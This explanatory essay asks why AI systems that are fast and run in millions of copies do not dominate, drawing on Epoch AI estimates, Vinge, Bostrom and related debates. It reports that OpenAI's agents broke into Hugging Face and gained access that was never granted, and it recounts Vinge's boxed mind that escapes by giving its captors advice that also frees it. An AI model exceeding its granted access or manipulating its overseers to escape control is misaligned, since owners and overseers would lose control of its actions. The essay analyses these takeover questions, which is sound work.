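# Why the speed and copyability of current AI systems have not yet given them dominance

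## How fast and how numerous AI systems are, and what power they hold

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of writing how text tends to continue, and it produces text one small piece at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all run on such models. Companies have connected these models to other software so that they can search the web, write and run programs, or work through a job of many steps while the user does something else. These systems have two digital advantages over human workers. They write much faster than a person can, and a company that has trained one model can run it in a very large number of sessions at the same time.

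Yet the systems control almost nothing of their own. They command no armies and hold no territory, and the companies that run them can end any session. Some people take this as a sign that fears of an AI takeover are mistaken. Others would expect roughly this at the current stage, whether or not the fears are sound.

AI systems' lack of power looks surprising because of an old argument from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor from several million years ago and remain close in anatomy and genes. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is about three times the size. That difference, with the language and accumulated know-how it made possible, was enough for humans to settle every continent, while chimpanzees survive only where people leave them room. So a modest gap in cognition can grow into an enormous gap in power. People who worry about advanced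 AI add that software would have advantages humans never had over chimpanzees, such as thinking a hundred times faster and producing ten thousand trained copies in an afternoon. If humans came to dominate without these advantages, they argue, a mind that has them should gain more power, and sooner.

Set out as premises, the puzzle looks like this:

1. Great speed and very many copies should give a mind great power.
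2. Today's AI systems are fast and run in very many copies.
3. Today's AI systems do not dominate the world or any part of it.

Hardly anyone disputes that current AI systems lack dominance. Whether they are fast and numerous in the sense that matters is partly a factual question, and there are figures for it. Most of the disagreement is about whether speed and copies should lead to dominance. Human evolution is evidence about what a better mind gains over a worse one, but humans did not win out over chimpanzees by thinking chimpanzee thoughts more quickly. Applying that evidence to speed and copies therefore takes a separate inference, which may hold only under conditions that the short form of the argument leaves out.

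### Copies, agents, ability and power

A trained model is a file containing a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which then normally stay fixed. A copy is one running session of that model, such as one person's chat or one job that a business has given it. Making another copy takes little computation because the training doesn't have to be repeated. The operator loads the weights onto chips once, many sessions can share those chips, and each further session adds only the computation for its own text.

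Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has done that arithmetic with rough numbers. It guesses that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of late 2025, uses 50 to 300 billion weights for every token, the unit in which these models handle text (about three quarters of an English word). Each weight takes about two operations, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion. At $10 per million tokens, a programming task that takes a software engineer an hour costs between $1 and $10 to run, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer's time. Each new engineer also needs some twenty years of upbringing and schooling first.

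Copies of one model have the same weights, and so the same general knowledge and skills, but they don't share conversations or memory. If one copy finds a faulty index in a client's database, the others won't have that information unless the first copy writes it somewhere they will read it or the developer later trains a new version on the record. Epoch AI points out that if millions of copies learned from their work and pooled what they learned, AI systems could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do.

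An agent is a copy that has tools and a task and takes many steps without asking a person at each one. The words "agent" and "autonomous" can suggest something that pursues its own purposes, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such systems, uses "autonomy" only for technical automation without a human in the loop, and explicitly not for independent volition. An agent's ability to work unsupervised all night does not show that it wants anything.

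Ability means the range and difficulty of the tasks that one copy can complete reliably, given as much time as it can use. This definition excludes speed, so a system that solves a problem in a minute has the same ability on that problem as one that takes an hour. One common measure is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, as measured by the testing organisation METR.

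Independent power is control over money, machines, people or territory that a system can use for its own ends and that others cannot easily withdraw. An agent with a company credit card lacks independent power because it spends on the company's behalf and the company can easily have the bank stop the card. Dominance is enough independent power to decide outcomes against the will of humanity's institutions. A system that kept itself running on servers its makers could not find would have some independent power but would still be far from able to overrule a government.

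### Epoch AI's estimate of human-equivalent workers

Counting copies of an AI system by session is not very informative, because one session might answer a question about cooking while another spends six hours rewriting a program. In October 2025, Epoch AI therefore estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could deploy. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day, counted only on tasks the AI can do. The estimate divides the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number that represents one person's day of work.

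Epoch AI estimated the numerator in two ways, one of which started from hardware. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the field's standard unit of computing power). Epoch assumed that 44% of that, or 480,000 chips, was running models for users, while the rest trained new models or ran experiments. Chips running a language model reach only a fraction of their top speed, which Epoch put at 5 to 30%. That leaves about 10^25 operations a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens at the number of operations per token given earlier.

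The other estimate started from usage. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year before, and Epoch extrapolated to about 4 billion a day by September. At an average of 4,000 tokens a message, that comes to 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch added a quarter to cover developers and businesses that call the models from their own programs, bringing the total to 20 trillion. A blend of the two estimates had a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models were handling around 35 trillion a day that summer, so the figure is not implausible.

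The denominator is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many tokens a person processes in a day. People think far more than they speak or write, so Epoch started from an estimate of the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

That answer assumes that a token from GPT-5 does as much work as a token of human thought. Epoch checked this using software tasks from METR, which times skilled people on the tasks it gives to models. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 3 to 33 times as many as the thinking-speed method allots to a person for the same time. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day amounts to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

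| Basis of the conversion | Tokens for one human working day | Human-equivalent workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought (380 words a minute) | 240,000 | about 80 million |
| GPT-5's use of tokens on METR's tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI's combination of the two | – | median 7 million; 90% interval 400,000 to about 300 million |

Epoch kept both conversions because the exchange rate depends on the task. In translation, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person would need, and software work goes the other way. The combined median of 7 million comes with an interval whose top is some 750 times its bottom. About all one can safely take from it is that the number probably lies in the millions. A different method, which compares the chips with an estimate of the computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000. (Epoch's post describes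 that as 500 times smaller than its own estimate; the two numbers it prints are in fact about 70 times apart.)

Seven million workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million. But as Epoch acknowledges, the count covers only tasks that the systems can already do. OpenAI could not have taken over the jobs of 7 million people in October 2025, because nearly every job includes tasks that the systems fail at however many tokens they use. The world's working population is also more than a hundred times larger than that. Epoch concluded that 7 million workers would not be enough to set off explosive economic growth, even if each could fully replace a person.

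Epoch estimates that the leading AI laboratories employ on the order of 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. If several million human-equivalent AI workers could do AI research, and their owner assigned them all to it, they would outnumber the humans in the field by hundreds to one. Whether the AI workforce is small or overwhelming therefore depends on what work it can do and what work people assign to it.

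### Compute, tokens, speed and agents in 2026

Epoch's estimate is a year old, and most of its inputs have changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly seventeen times as much as two years earlier. About half of the year's computing went to running models for users, which works out to some 870,000 H100 equivalents, against 480,000 in the October calculation. If nothing else changed, the 7 million human-equivalent workers would become about 13 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of roughly another fourfold increase in computing power for OpenAI and Anthropic over 2026. The same crude scaling would then give OpenAI about 50 million human-equivalent workers by the end of this year. That figure is very uncertain,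 because it carries over all the uncertainty of the original estimate and also assumes that newer models use as much computing power per token and need as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did.

OpenAI is also only one of several large developers. Epoch's median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.6 million H100 equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company. Including OpenAI, the five had about 6 million. Chipmakers had by then sold the equivalent of some 20 million H100s worldwide, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation, so the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the world's working AI chips. The rest ran smaller developers' models, openly available models, and systems other than language models, such as the software that picks what a social network shows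 next. Many more copies could run on existing chips if the owners wanted to use them that way.

Google publishes the most about how many tokens its models process. According to Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, they processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion a month in the spring of 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion a month by May 2026. Outside software's use of the models through Google's API has also grown. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported 7 billion tokens a minute in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). The rate was about 19 billion in May 2026 and nearly 32 billion by late October, up 40% in three months, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the October rate was more than four times that of the year before, in a statement reprinted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad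 Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026).

Google's 32 billion tokens a minute comes to 46 trillion a day, through only one of the company's channels. Applying Epoch's division to that figure would give too high a result, because Google counts the tokens its models read as well as those they write. An agent working on a large program may reread the same files at every step, so it can read far more than it writes, and we would not credit a human worker with another day's labour for rereading a page. Google's numbers are good evidence that usage grew about fourfold in a year, but they are poor evidence of how many workers the systems amount to.

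#### Speed

Epoch's conversion puts human thought at 240,000 tokens in eight hours, or about eight tokens a second. Chatbots visibly write faster than that. Developers tend to publish speed as a ratio to their competitors. Pichai claims that Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026, produces output four times as fast as other frontier models, and that a special version for Google's programming tool is twelve times as fast. He made these comparisons on stage while promoting his company's product, though a gap that wide would be hard to invent.

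A model that writes quickly may not finish a task quickly, because it can use many more tokens than a person would need. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, which is six times the speed of human thought by Epoch's estimate. By METR's figures, a task that takes a skilled person an hour would take the model between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. If all of those are output, the model would need between 33 minutes and five and a half hours, so it would work at somewhere between twice the person's speed and a fifth of it. A model that writes twelve times faster than this one would need between three minutes and half an hour, which is a real advantage over the person. Some of the tokens in METR's count may be ones the model reads, which is faster than writing, so the slow end of each range is probably too slow.

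The number of copies running at once follows from the same assumptions. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. At 50 tokens a second per session, that is some 4.4 million simultaneous sessions at one company in the autumn of 2025. Most were presumably brief chats.

#### Agents at work

The best figure for agents in the strict sense comes from Anthropic, which published several measurements of its own operations in September 2026. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given moment on the company's most-used internal platform. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) puts the number at more than 30,000. Having 30,000 agents working at any moment is equivalent to 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day. The count covers only that one platform and excludes any agents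 run by Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, this means the model can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude does at least large chunks under close human direction. It did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. The company did the rating itself, on a scale developed by Epoch AI, and proposes that a third party could check such ratings in future. If these ratings are accurate, Anthropic has a very large number of agents that still need human supervision throughout their work.

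Judging by tokens, Google's use has grown even faster. The tools its developers use processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than 3 trillion in May, and Pichai said the amount had been doubling every few weeks. He also put top companies' use at around 1 trillion tokens a day.

The premise that today's AI systems are fast and numerous holds up well enough. They write several times faster than human thought and run in millions of sessions at once. But on the part of human work that they can do, each developer's systems deliver the equivalent of a few million to a few tens of millions of people, and this estimate is little more than a guess.

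### Longer thinking or more copies

A company can use its chips to run more copies of a model or to improve each copy's answers. Since late 2024, models have been able to write out long stretches of working before they answer, and on hard problems more working tends to produce better answers. People in the field call this thinking longer, or using more compute at inference (running a model, as opposed to training it). A token of working takes the same arithmetic as any other token, and a fixed number of chips can produce a fixed number of tokens each day, so the more working each copy does, the fewer copies the company can run.

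Epoch's calculation shows how sharply the number of AI workers falls as each uses more tokens. OpenAI's entire supply in the autumn of 2025 was 19 trillion tokens a day. If a model needs 100,000 tokens to do an hour of human work, that supply is equivalent to 24 million workers. At 1 million tokens, it is equivalent to 2.4 million. If the model thinks ten times longer still, the number drops to about 240,000, roughly the staff of one large corporation.

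*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, an essay with figures from 2024, suggests that the first AI to match the best human experts may exist in small numbers, because it may reach that level only by thinking at great length and expense. Earlier estimates had assumed that a company could switch its training chips to running such an AI and immediately have tens or hundreds of millions of expert equivalents. In the essay's example, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples every year, it reaches about $15 million an hour after three years. If a top human expert costs $300 an hour and the first AI to match one costs ten times as much, that budget would run 5,000 AIs at a time. Because they work round the clock, about four times the hours of a human, they would be worth 20,000 human experts.

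Twenty thousand experts is a useful research organisation, but it is a thousand times fewer than the low end of the older estimates. The result depends most on the assumed factor of ten in cost, which the essay picks for illustration. The spending assumption has roughly matched events so far. Tripling $5 billion each year for two years gives $45 billion, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's commitment for 2026 is about $50 billion.

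It is unclear how long such a shortage would last. The essay notes that GPT-4o mini did roughly the work of the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price, about a year and a half after the older model was trained. That is an efficiency gain of some twentyfold a year, though the essay admits to having picked a striking case. If AI research speeds up and the gain becomes fiftyfold, 20,000 workers turn into a million within a year. A commenter suggested that the shortage might last only three months and would then make little difference. The essayist accepted that three months or less was plausible but argued that the shortage would still matter, because when prices fall, the money that used to buy expert-level systems buys systems well beyond expert level, and the best systems remain scarce and expensive.

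Another commenter objected to counting AIs in human equivalents. A system may be ten times as good as a person at running many experiments quickly but barely better at thinking of a new idea, and a single number of "workers" hides this difference, which is the most important thing to know. The essayist replied that the count is still a safe lower bound for a system that beats people at practically everything. Today's systems don't, so the objection holds for them. Epoch's figure of 7 million applies only to the things GPT-5 does well.

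Claims about how many copies of a model are running and claims about its ability often describe the model in different settings. A model may have used an enormous number of tokens to solve the very hard problem its company reports, while most of its reported millions of copies are giving short answers to ordinary questions. The available chips could not run millions of copies that each work at the level of the best result.

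### What the systems control

Despite all this activity, AI systems hold very little independent power. Agents spend their users' money and run mostly on chips owned by cloud providers, from whom even OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Anthropic's agents work under a monitor that, according to Infobae, blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Google's models have some influence over what the Gemini app's billion users read, but Google decides what the app does and can change it overnight. The events of 2026 that come closest to an exception are break-ins. OpenAI disclosed, according to Engadget, that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents gained access that the owners had never granted, which is a reason to take the question of dominance seriously, but they were still far from having control that others could not easily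 withdraw.

People who accept these facts explain them in four ways. Some say that speed and copying only multiply the ability of a single copy, so even a huge number of copies gains little power if each lacks what power requires. Others hold the threshold view, that digital advantages yield little power below some level of general competence, meaning the ability to handle unfamiliar, long and messy tasks without help, and a great deal of power above it. A third group thinks it is too early to tell, because capable agents have existed for only a short time and even a system able to gain power would need longer than that to gather it. A fourth group says that people hold the power whatever the systems can do, because people own the chips, the money and the legal rights, and being fast and numerous doesn't transfer any of these to an AI system.

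## The view that speed and copies multiply ability and cannot replace it

One explanation for AI systems' lack of power is that speed and copying multiply the abilities a system has but cannot supply the ones it lacks. If one copy can write a sound page of code in a minute, a thousand copies can write a thousand pages in that minute. But a thousand copies of a system that cannot run a company still cannot run one, however fast they work. The idea is older than language models, and its best-known illustration is a dog's mind run at very high speed.

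### Vinge's dog

The dog appears in *The Singularity* (1993), a paper that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave at a NASA symposium. Vinge was arguing against a proposal to build very intelligent machines and keep them locked up. He imagined a prisoner held at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner would surely come up with advice that the captors found helpful and that also happened to set the prisoner free. For the captors, three of the prisoner's years would last about a minute and a half.

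Vinge called this kind of fast but otherwise human mind "weak superhumanity". He thought strong superhumanity would take more than running a human-equivalent mind faster, and he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind sped up enormously: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a millionfold speed-up, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours, but Vinge clearly expected no human insight from them. He added that the result might be different if someone first cleverly rewired the dog's mind.

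People who quote Vinge's example of the dog tend to leave out the prisoner described a few sentences earlier. The prisoner gets a similar speed-up and escapes, because the prisoner starts with a human mind. Vinge's paper therefore supports the claim that speed cannot replace ability, but it gives no reassurance about a fast system that already has the ability of a capable adult.

### The Extropians' poodles

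Four years later Nick Bostrom, a philosopher writing a paper on superintelligence, asked the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technological change, whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough, and whether a dog's would. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, argued half-jokingly that both could. The argument relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following simple rules and that can, with the right program, carry out any computation. A person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can follow such rules by hand. If thinking is a form of computation, a fast enough person could work through the program of a superintelligence and arrive at its answers.

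Bostrom then replaced the person with twenty poodles. A trainer teaches the dogs to press a paw in response to coloured lights, which is all the machine's basic operations require, and an engineer copies their brains into a very fast computer. The dogs eventually get bored and make mistakes, but they don't all get bored at once, so the system takes the majority's answer and gives any dogs that disagree a virtual electric shock.

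Hal Finney (1997), a software developer, objected in *Re: Genius dogs* that Bostrom had assumed the superintelligent program already existed, when the interesting question is how hard it would be to write. Any intelligence in the set-up would belong to the program the dogs were running, not to the dogs. Yudkowsky (1997), later a prominent writer on AI risk, made the same point in the thread, arguing that it makes no difference whether a human, a dog or a computer carries out the operations.

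Finney made the stronger claim that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long or hard they thought. He suggested testing this by giving someone of average intelligence unlimited time on hard problems from Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, though he worried about cheating. The Swedish researcher Sandberg (1997) drew the distinction behind this claim, between qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, and quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. Speeding up a mind increases only the quantitative kind.

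In *Re: Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) conceded that the poodles were silly and that only the whole system would be superintelligent. But he still thought the recipe for general intelligence might be very short, perhaps short enough to fit on the back of an envelope, and hopelessly inefficient on any real computer. A person who had been taught such a recipe and thought a million times faster would then count as a superintelligence.

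So Finney and Bostrom disagreed mainly about how much an ordinary mind must be given before speed becomes useful. Bostrom's fast thinker needs the recipe and the motivation to follow it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that very powerful AI is possible, but it grants Finney's point with an example about an ant. With billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, an ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and somebody would have had to set the ant up to use them well.

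### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

By 2014 Bostrom had turned the question into a classification. The third chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises, distinguishes three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of anything that exists now.
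- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

The guide compares them to ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Today's models write faster than people think, but they don't meet this definition because they fail at many things an ordinary employee does. His second form, collective superintelligence, is a large group of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields. Millions of copies of today's models don't meet that definition either, because together they don't outperform humanity's institutions across such fields. Speed and numbers are each only part of what these definitions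 require.

Speed helps with a long chain of steps where each depends on the last, while more workers help when the work can be divided into parts. In the guide's example, a person who runs at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom suggests that a loose collective may be unable to solve some problems at all, because their parts are so interdependent that nobody can verify one part of a solution on its own.

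He also claims that each form could in time develop the technology to create the other two. He calls this having the same indirect reach, and says present-day humans have it too, assuming we can eventually build a superintelligence. If Bostrom is right, indirect reach implies little about power at any given moment, because humans already have it and can do very few of the things a superintelligence could do this year. Speed and copies may well lead to greater ability in time and still be a poor substitute for it until then.

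### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a copy solves a problem on a single try with probability *p*, the tries are independent, and a reliable checker recognises a correct answer. Then *N* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Chance that one try succeeds | Number of tries | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
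| 2% | 100 | 87% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 63% |
| 0 | any number | 0 |

In the top row, a hundred copies of a model that nearly always fails make a system that usually succeeds. One copy that works a hundred times faster has the same effect, because it can make the hundred tries itself. If it learns from each failure, it can do better still, because *p* rises as it goes. An even chance of success takes about 0.7/*p* tries, so 7 million workers (Epoch AI's median figure for OpenAI) making one try each would have an even chance on a problem that a single copy solves once in ten million tries. The multiplier view is therefore wrong if it means that large numbers bring only more of the same results, since they also bring results that one copy would practically never reach.

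The bottom row, where *p* is zero, is the case of Vinge's dog. Few tasks have a *p* of exactly zero, but for today's models the more important cases are tasks with many steps, because *p* shrinks quickly with each step. Suppose a job has 23 steps, a copy gets each step right half the time, and nobody can check anything until the end. One try in about 8 million succeeds, so 7 million tries have a 57% chance of producing a success. With 28 steps the chance falls to about 3%. A better model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish the 28-step job in about 5% of its tries, so a hundred copies trying once each would almost certainly produce a success, while 7 million copies of the worse model would probably all fail.

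If somebody can check each step before the next begins, the worse model needs only two tries a step on average, or about 56 tries for the whole 28-step job. A similar idea came up on the Extropians list, where Damien Sullivan, posting as The Low Golden Willow (1997), suggested that a universal recipe for intelligence already existed: do a number of things, see what happens, pick what worked best, and repeat. Evolution works like this and produced human minds without any insight. Bostrom's reply started from the assumption of a "fitness function", a checker that can score partial successes. Finney, whom Bostrom (1997) quoted later that week, noted that a computer repeating evolution's search by brute force might have to simulate much of the biosphere as well as the brains in it, which he guessed would multiply the work by ten thousand or a hundred thousand. Blind search can replace insight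 if it has a score to follow and an enormous amount of computing power.

The formula also leaves out the consequences of failure. An agent can throw away a program that fails its tests on a private machine and write another, but failure does lasting harm to most attempts to gain money or influence against opposition. A failed fraud brings in the police, and a government that discovers one attempt to subvert it starts looking for others. If the multiplier view is right, AI systems should do best where checks are automatic and failures have few consequences, as in programming, mathematics and breaking into computers. They should do much worse at running an organisation or winning a political struggle. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face fits that pattern, because an intruder learns at once whether an attack on a computer has worked.

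### When nobody can recognise the right answer

The formula is useful only if the answers can be checked. If each try has a 2% chance of being correct, a hundred tries will probably include a correct answer, but picking one at random still gives a 2% chance of being right.

An imperfect checker helps only if its error rate is low compared with *p*, the chance that a copy solves the problem, so harder problems need more reliable checkers. Suppose 10,000 copies attempt a problem that each solves with probability 0.01%, and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers. On average, it will pass one correct answer and about a hundred incorrect ones. With ten times as many copies, it would pass ten correct answers and about a thousand incorrect ones, so the user would be no better off.

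Copies can also vote, which amplifies whatever tendency they already have. If a question has two possible answers and each copy is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time, but if each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Bostrom's poodles depend on this, because a trained poodle nearly always gives the correct response. If each dog were right 95% of the time and the dogs erred independently, half or more of the twenty would be wrong in about one in a hundred million operations.

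### Shared errors among copies

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they share the same misconceptions. Their answers vary somewhat, because models usually choose words partly at random and users give them different instructions, but the copies still have the same knowledge and the same gaps.

An average success rate can hide this problem. Imagine two models that each succeed on 2% of their tries over a set of a hundred problems. One has a 2% chance on every problem, so a hundred tries at each will solve about 87 of them. The other always solves the same two problems and never the rest, so a hundred tries at each will still solve only two. Real models presumably lie between these extremes, and the same number of extra copies helps some far more than others.

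Averaging estimates has a similar limit. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates is only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, estimates from twenty copies count as about four independent estimates, and those from a million copies count as five.

Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors,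 even when different companies had built them.

The study compared different models. Copies of a single model should share at least as many mistakes, though the study did not measure that. The finding also weakens the case for the obvious remedy of having another company's model check the work. If the best models tend to make the same mistakes, a mixed group of them provides fewer independent checks than its size suggests.

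### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is often quoted for the idea that AI will soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the phrase sums up a list of properties. The system he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own. Amodei adds the digital advantages only after these abilities. The system's owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.

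Most of the ability in that description is therefore a premise. Amodei assumes each copy is a genius and asks what millions of them could do, rather than arguing that millions of fast copies add up to genius. Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI, likewise starts from copies with human-level ability when he argues that sheer numbers could be dangerous. Millions of copies already exist, but this doesn't show that the country of geniuses has arrived and turned out to be harmless, because each copy would also have to be a genius.

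In some fields, models are getting closer to having the ability that speed and copies would multiply. They now solve research problems in mathematics that had defeated specialists, and Claude, by Anthropic's own rating, leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. Anyone who attributes the lack of dominance to low ability therefore has to specify which abilities are still missing. The most plausible candidates are those suggested by the arithmetic, such as completing long tasks with no check before the end and making judgments that nobody can mark as right or wrong.

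### Whether quantity can turn into quality

The main objection is that humans have achieved what they have largely through numbers. No individual could design and build an airliner from ore and crude oil in a lifetime, but a few hundred thousand people of ordinary ability, organised into firms and supply chains, do it routinely. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* called present-day humanity clearly superintelligent relative to any single person. If people can do so much more together than alone, it seems arbitrary to deny that copies of a model could do the same.

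Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with an Earth that has a million times our population. If someone of Einstein's calibre is born once in every ten billion births, this planet would have 700,000 such people alive at once. But its advantage comes from variety. People differ in ability, so a large population contains rare people far above the average, and the rest can learn from what they discover. Copying a model only produces more of the same mind, so a million copies don't include an Einstein unless the model is already that capable.

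People also learn on the job and teach what they learn. A hunter-gatherer band uses skills that earlier generations worked out and passed down, so even a small group benefits from what a great many people learned. Copies of today's models mostly don't pool what they learn. This is an engineering limit that developers are working to remove. If they succeed, large numbers of copies could become much more useful than they are now, even if no single copy started out cleverer.

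Even among humans, it is unclear how much larger numbers add. A commenter on the reading group's guide counted significant advances in four lists and reported that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so by that count total output hardly changed. The commenter blamed organisation, because no scientist can read more than a small fraction of what the others publish. Other participants thought that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene and said that each publishable experiment was far more complicated than the one before. He also doubted that a scientific establishment cut back to its eighteenth-century size could keep up today's progress.

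These were informal counts, and lists of famous discoveries may favour a fixed number of heroes in each generation. Still, under both explanations, large numbers of able people achieve things that small numbers can't, though with steeply diminishing returns. The claim that numbers never raise ability is therefore too strong. A group can be more able than any of its members when they can do parts of the task, notice one another's mistakes and combine their work. Adding more dogs doesn't help produce an airliner because dogs can't do any of these things for that task.

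Speed also supports the objection in another way, because fast minds could spend their time making better minds. Vinge expected this, and quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". By that argument, a system that started with only speed might soon gain the other abilities it lacked.

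Ramez Naam, a technology writer whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, doubted on mathematical grounds that AI systems designing their successors would cause an intelligence explosion. His argument assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then solve a design problem twice as hard, which would produce a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be only about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so the process would die out. The essay replies that Naam holds resources fixed, whereas a capable system might get more computing power, work for longer or run more copies. It adds that a small advantage at many tasks can compound into a large one, and that practical problems seldom require the perfect general solutions on which the most discouraging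 mathematical results depend.

The reply is fair, but neither Naam's square law nor the essay's compounding is a measurement of how AI research responds to more effort. Even on the optimistic assumptions, speed leads to power through ability. Systems have to be good enough at AI research to find improvements, and the improved systems then do what the earlier ones could not. People who hold the multiplier view can accept all of that, but they can't take much reassurance from it, because "speed cannot replace ability" leaves open whether speed will produce ability, and how soon. Claude's share of Anthropic's research suggests that the ability being multiplied there is already well above zero, though people still direct the work.

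### Observations that would count against the view

The view becomes true by definition unless researchers measure the ability of a single copy separately and in advance. Without that measurement, a defender can always say that a successful group of copies must have had the ability all along.

The view that copies only multiply ability could be tested with a long task that a model cannot do alone. One copy would attempt it 10,000 times, with tools, a place to keep notes and as many tokens as it could use. If every run failed, the usual statistical rule would give 95% confidence that its chance of success was below 0.03%. A hundred copies of the same model would then work on the task together, with no better model or person to guide or check them. If each had the same chance of success as the copy working alone, at least one would succeed by luck at most about 3% of the time. If the group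 succeeded on half its attempts, cooperation would have created an ability that no single copy had. The same result across many unfamiliar tasks would refute the view. The closest experiments so far add agents while keeping the model fixed.

Events outside the laboratory could also count against the view. If many copies together gained lasting control of money or machines against determined opposition, while single copies still did badly on long, messy tasks, low ability in each copy would no longer explain why AI systems had lacked power before.

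## The view that general competence must first pass a threshold

People who hold the threshold view expect AI systems to have almost no power until each copy has general competence, and a great deal afterwards. They therefore think that the little power AI systems hold today is a poor guide to what they will hold after a few more doublings in ability or number of copies. It would be a fair guide if power were simply ability multiplied by numbers, because doubling either would then double the systems' influence.

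Suppose an AI agent runs a small online shop and loses a dollar a day because it sometimes orders the wrong stock or mishandles a complaint. Nobody would want ten thousand such shops. If a slightly better model makes a dollar a day, its owner has a reason to open as many shops as the market can support, even though the two models might be hard to tell apart on a test. The need for supervision sets a similar limit on copying. While agents need human help every few hours, an owner can use only as many as the available staff can help, and those staff can also see what the agents are doing and stop them.

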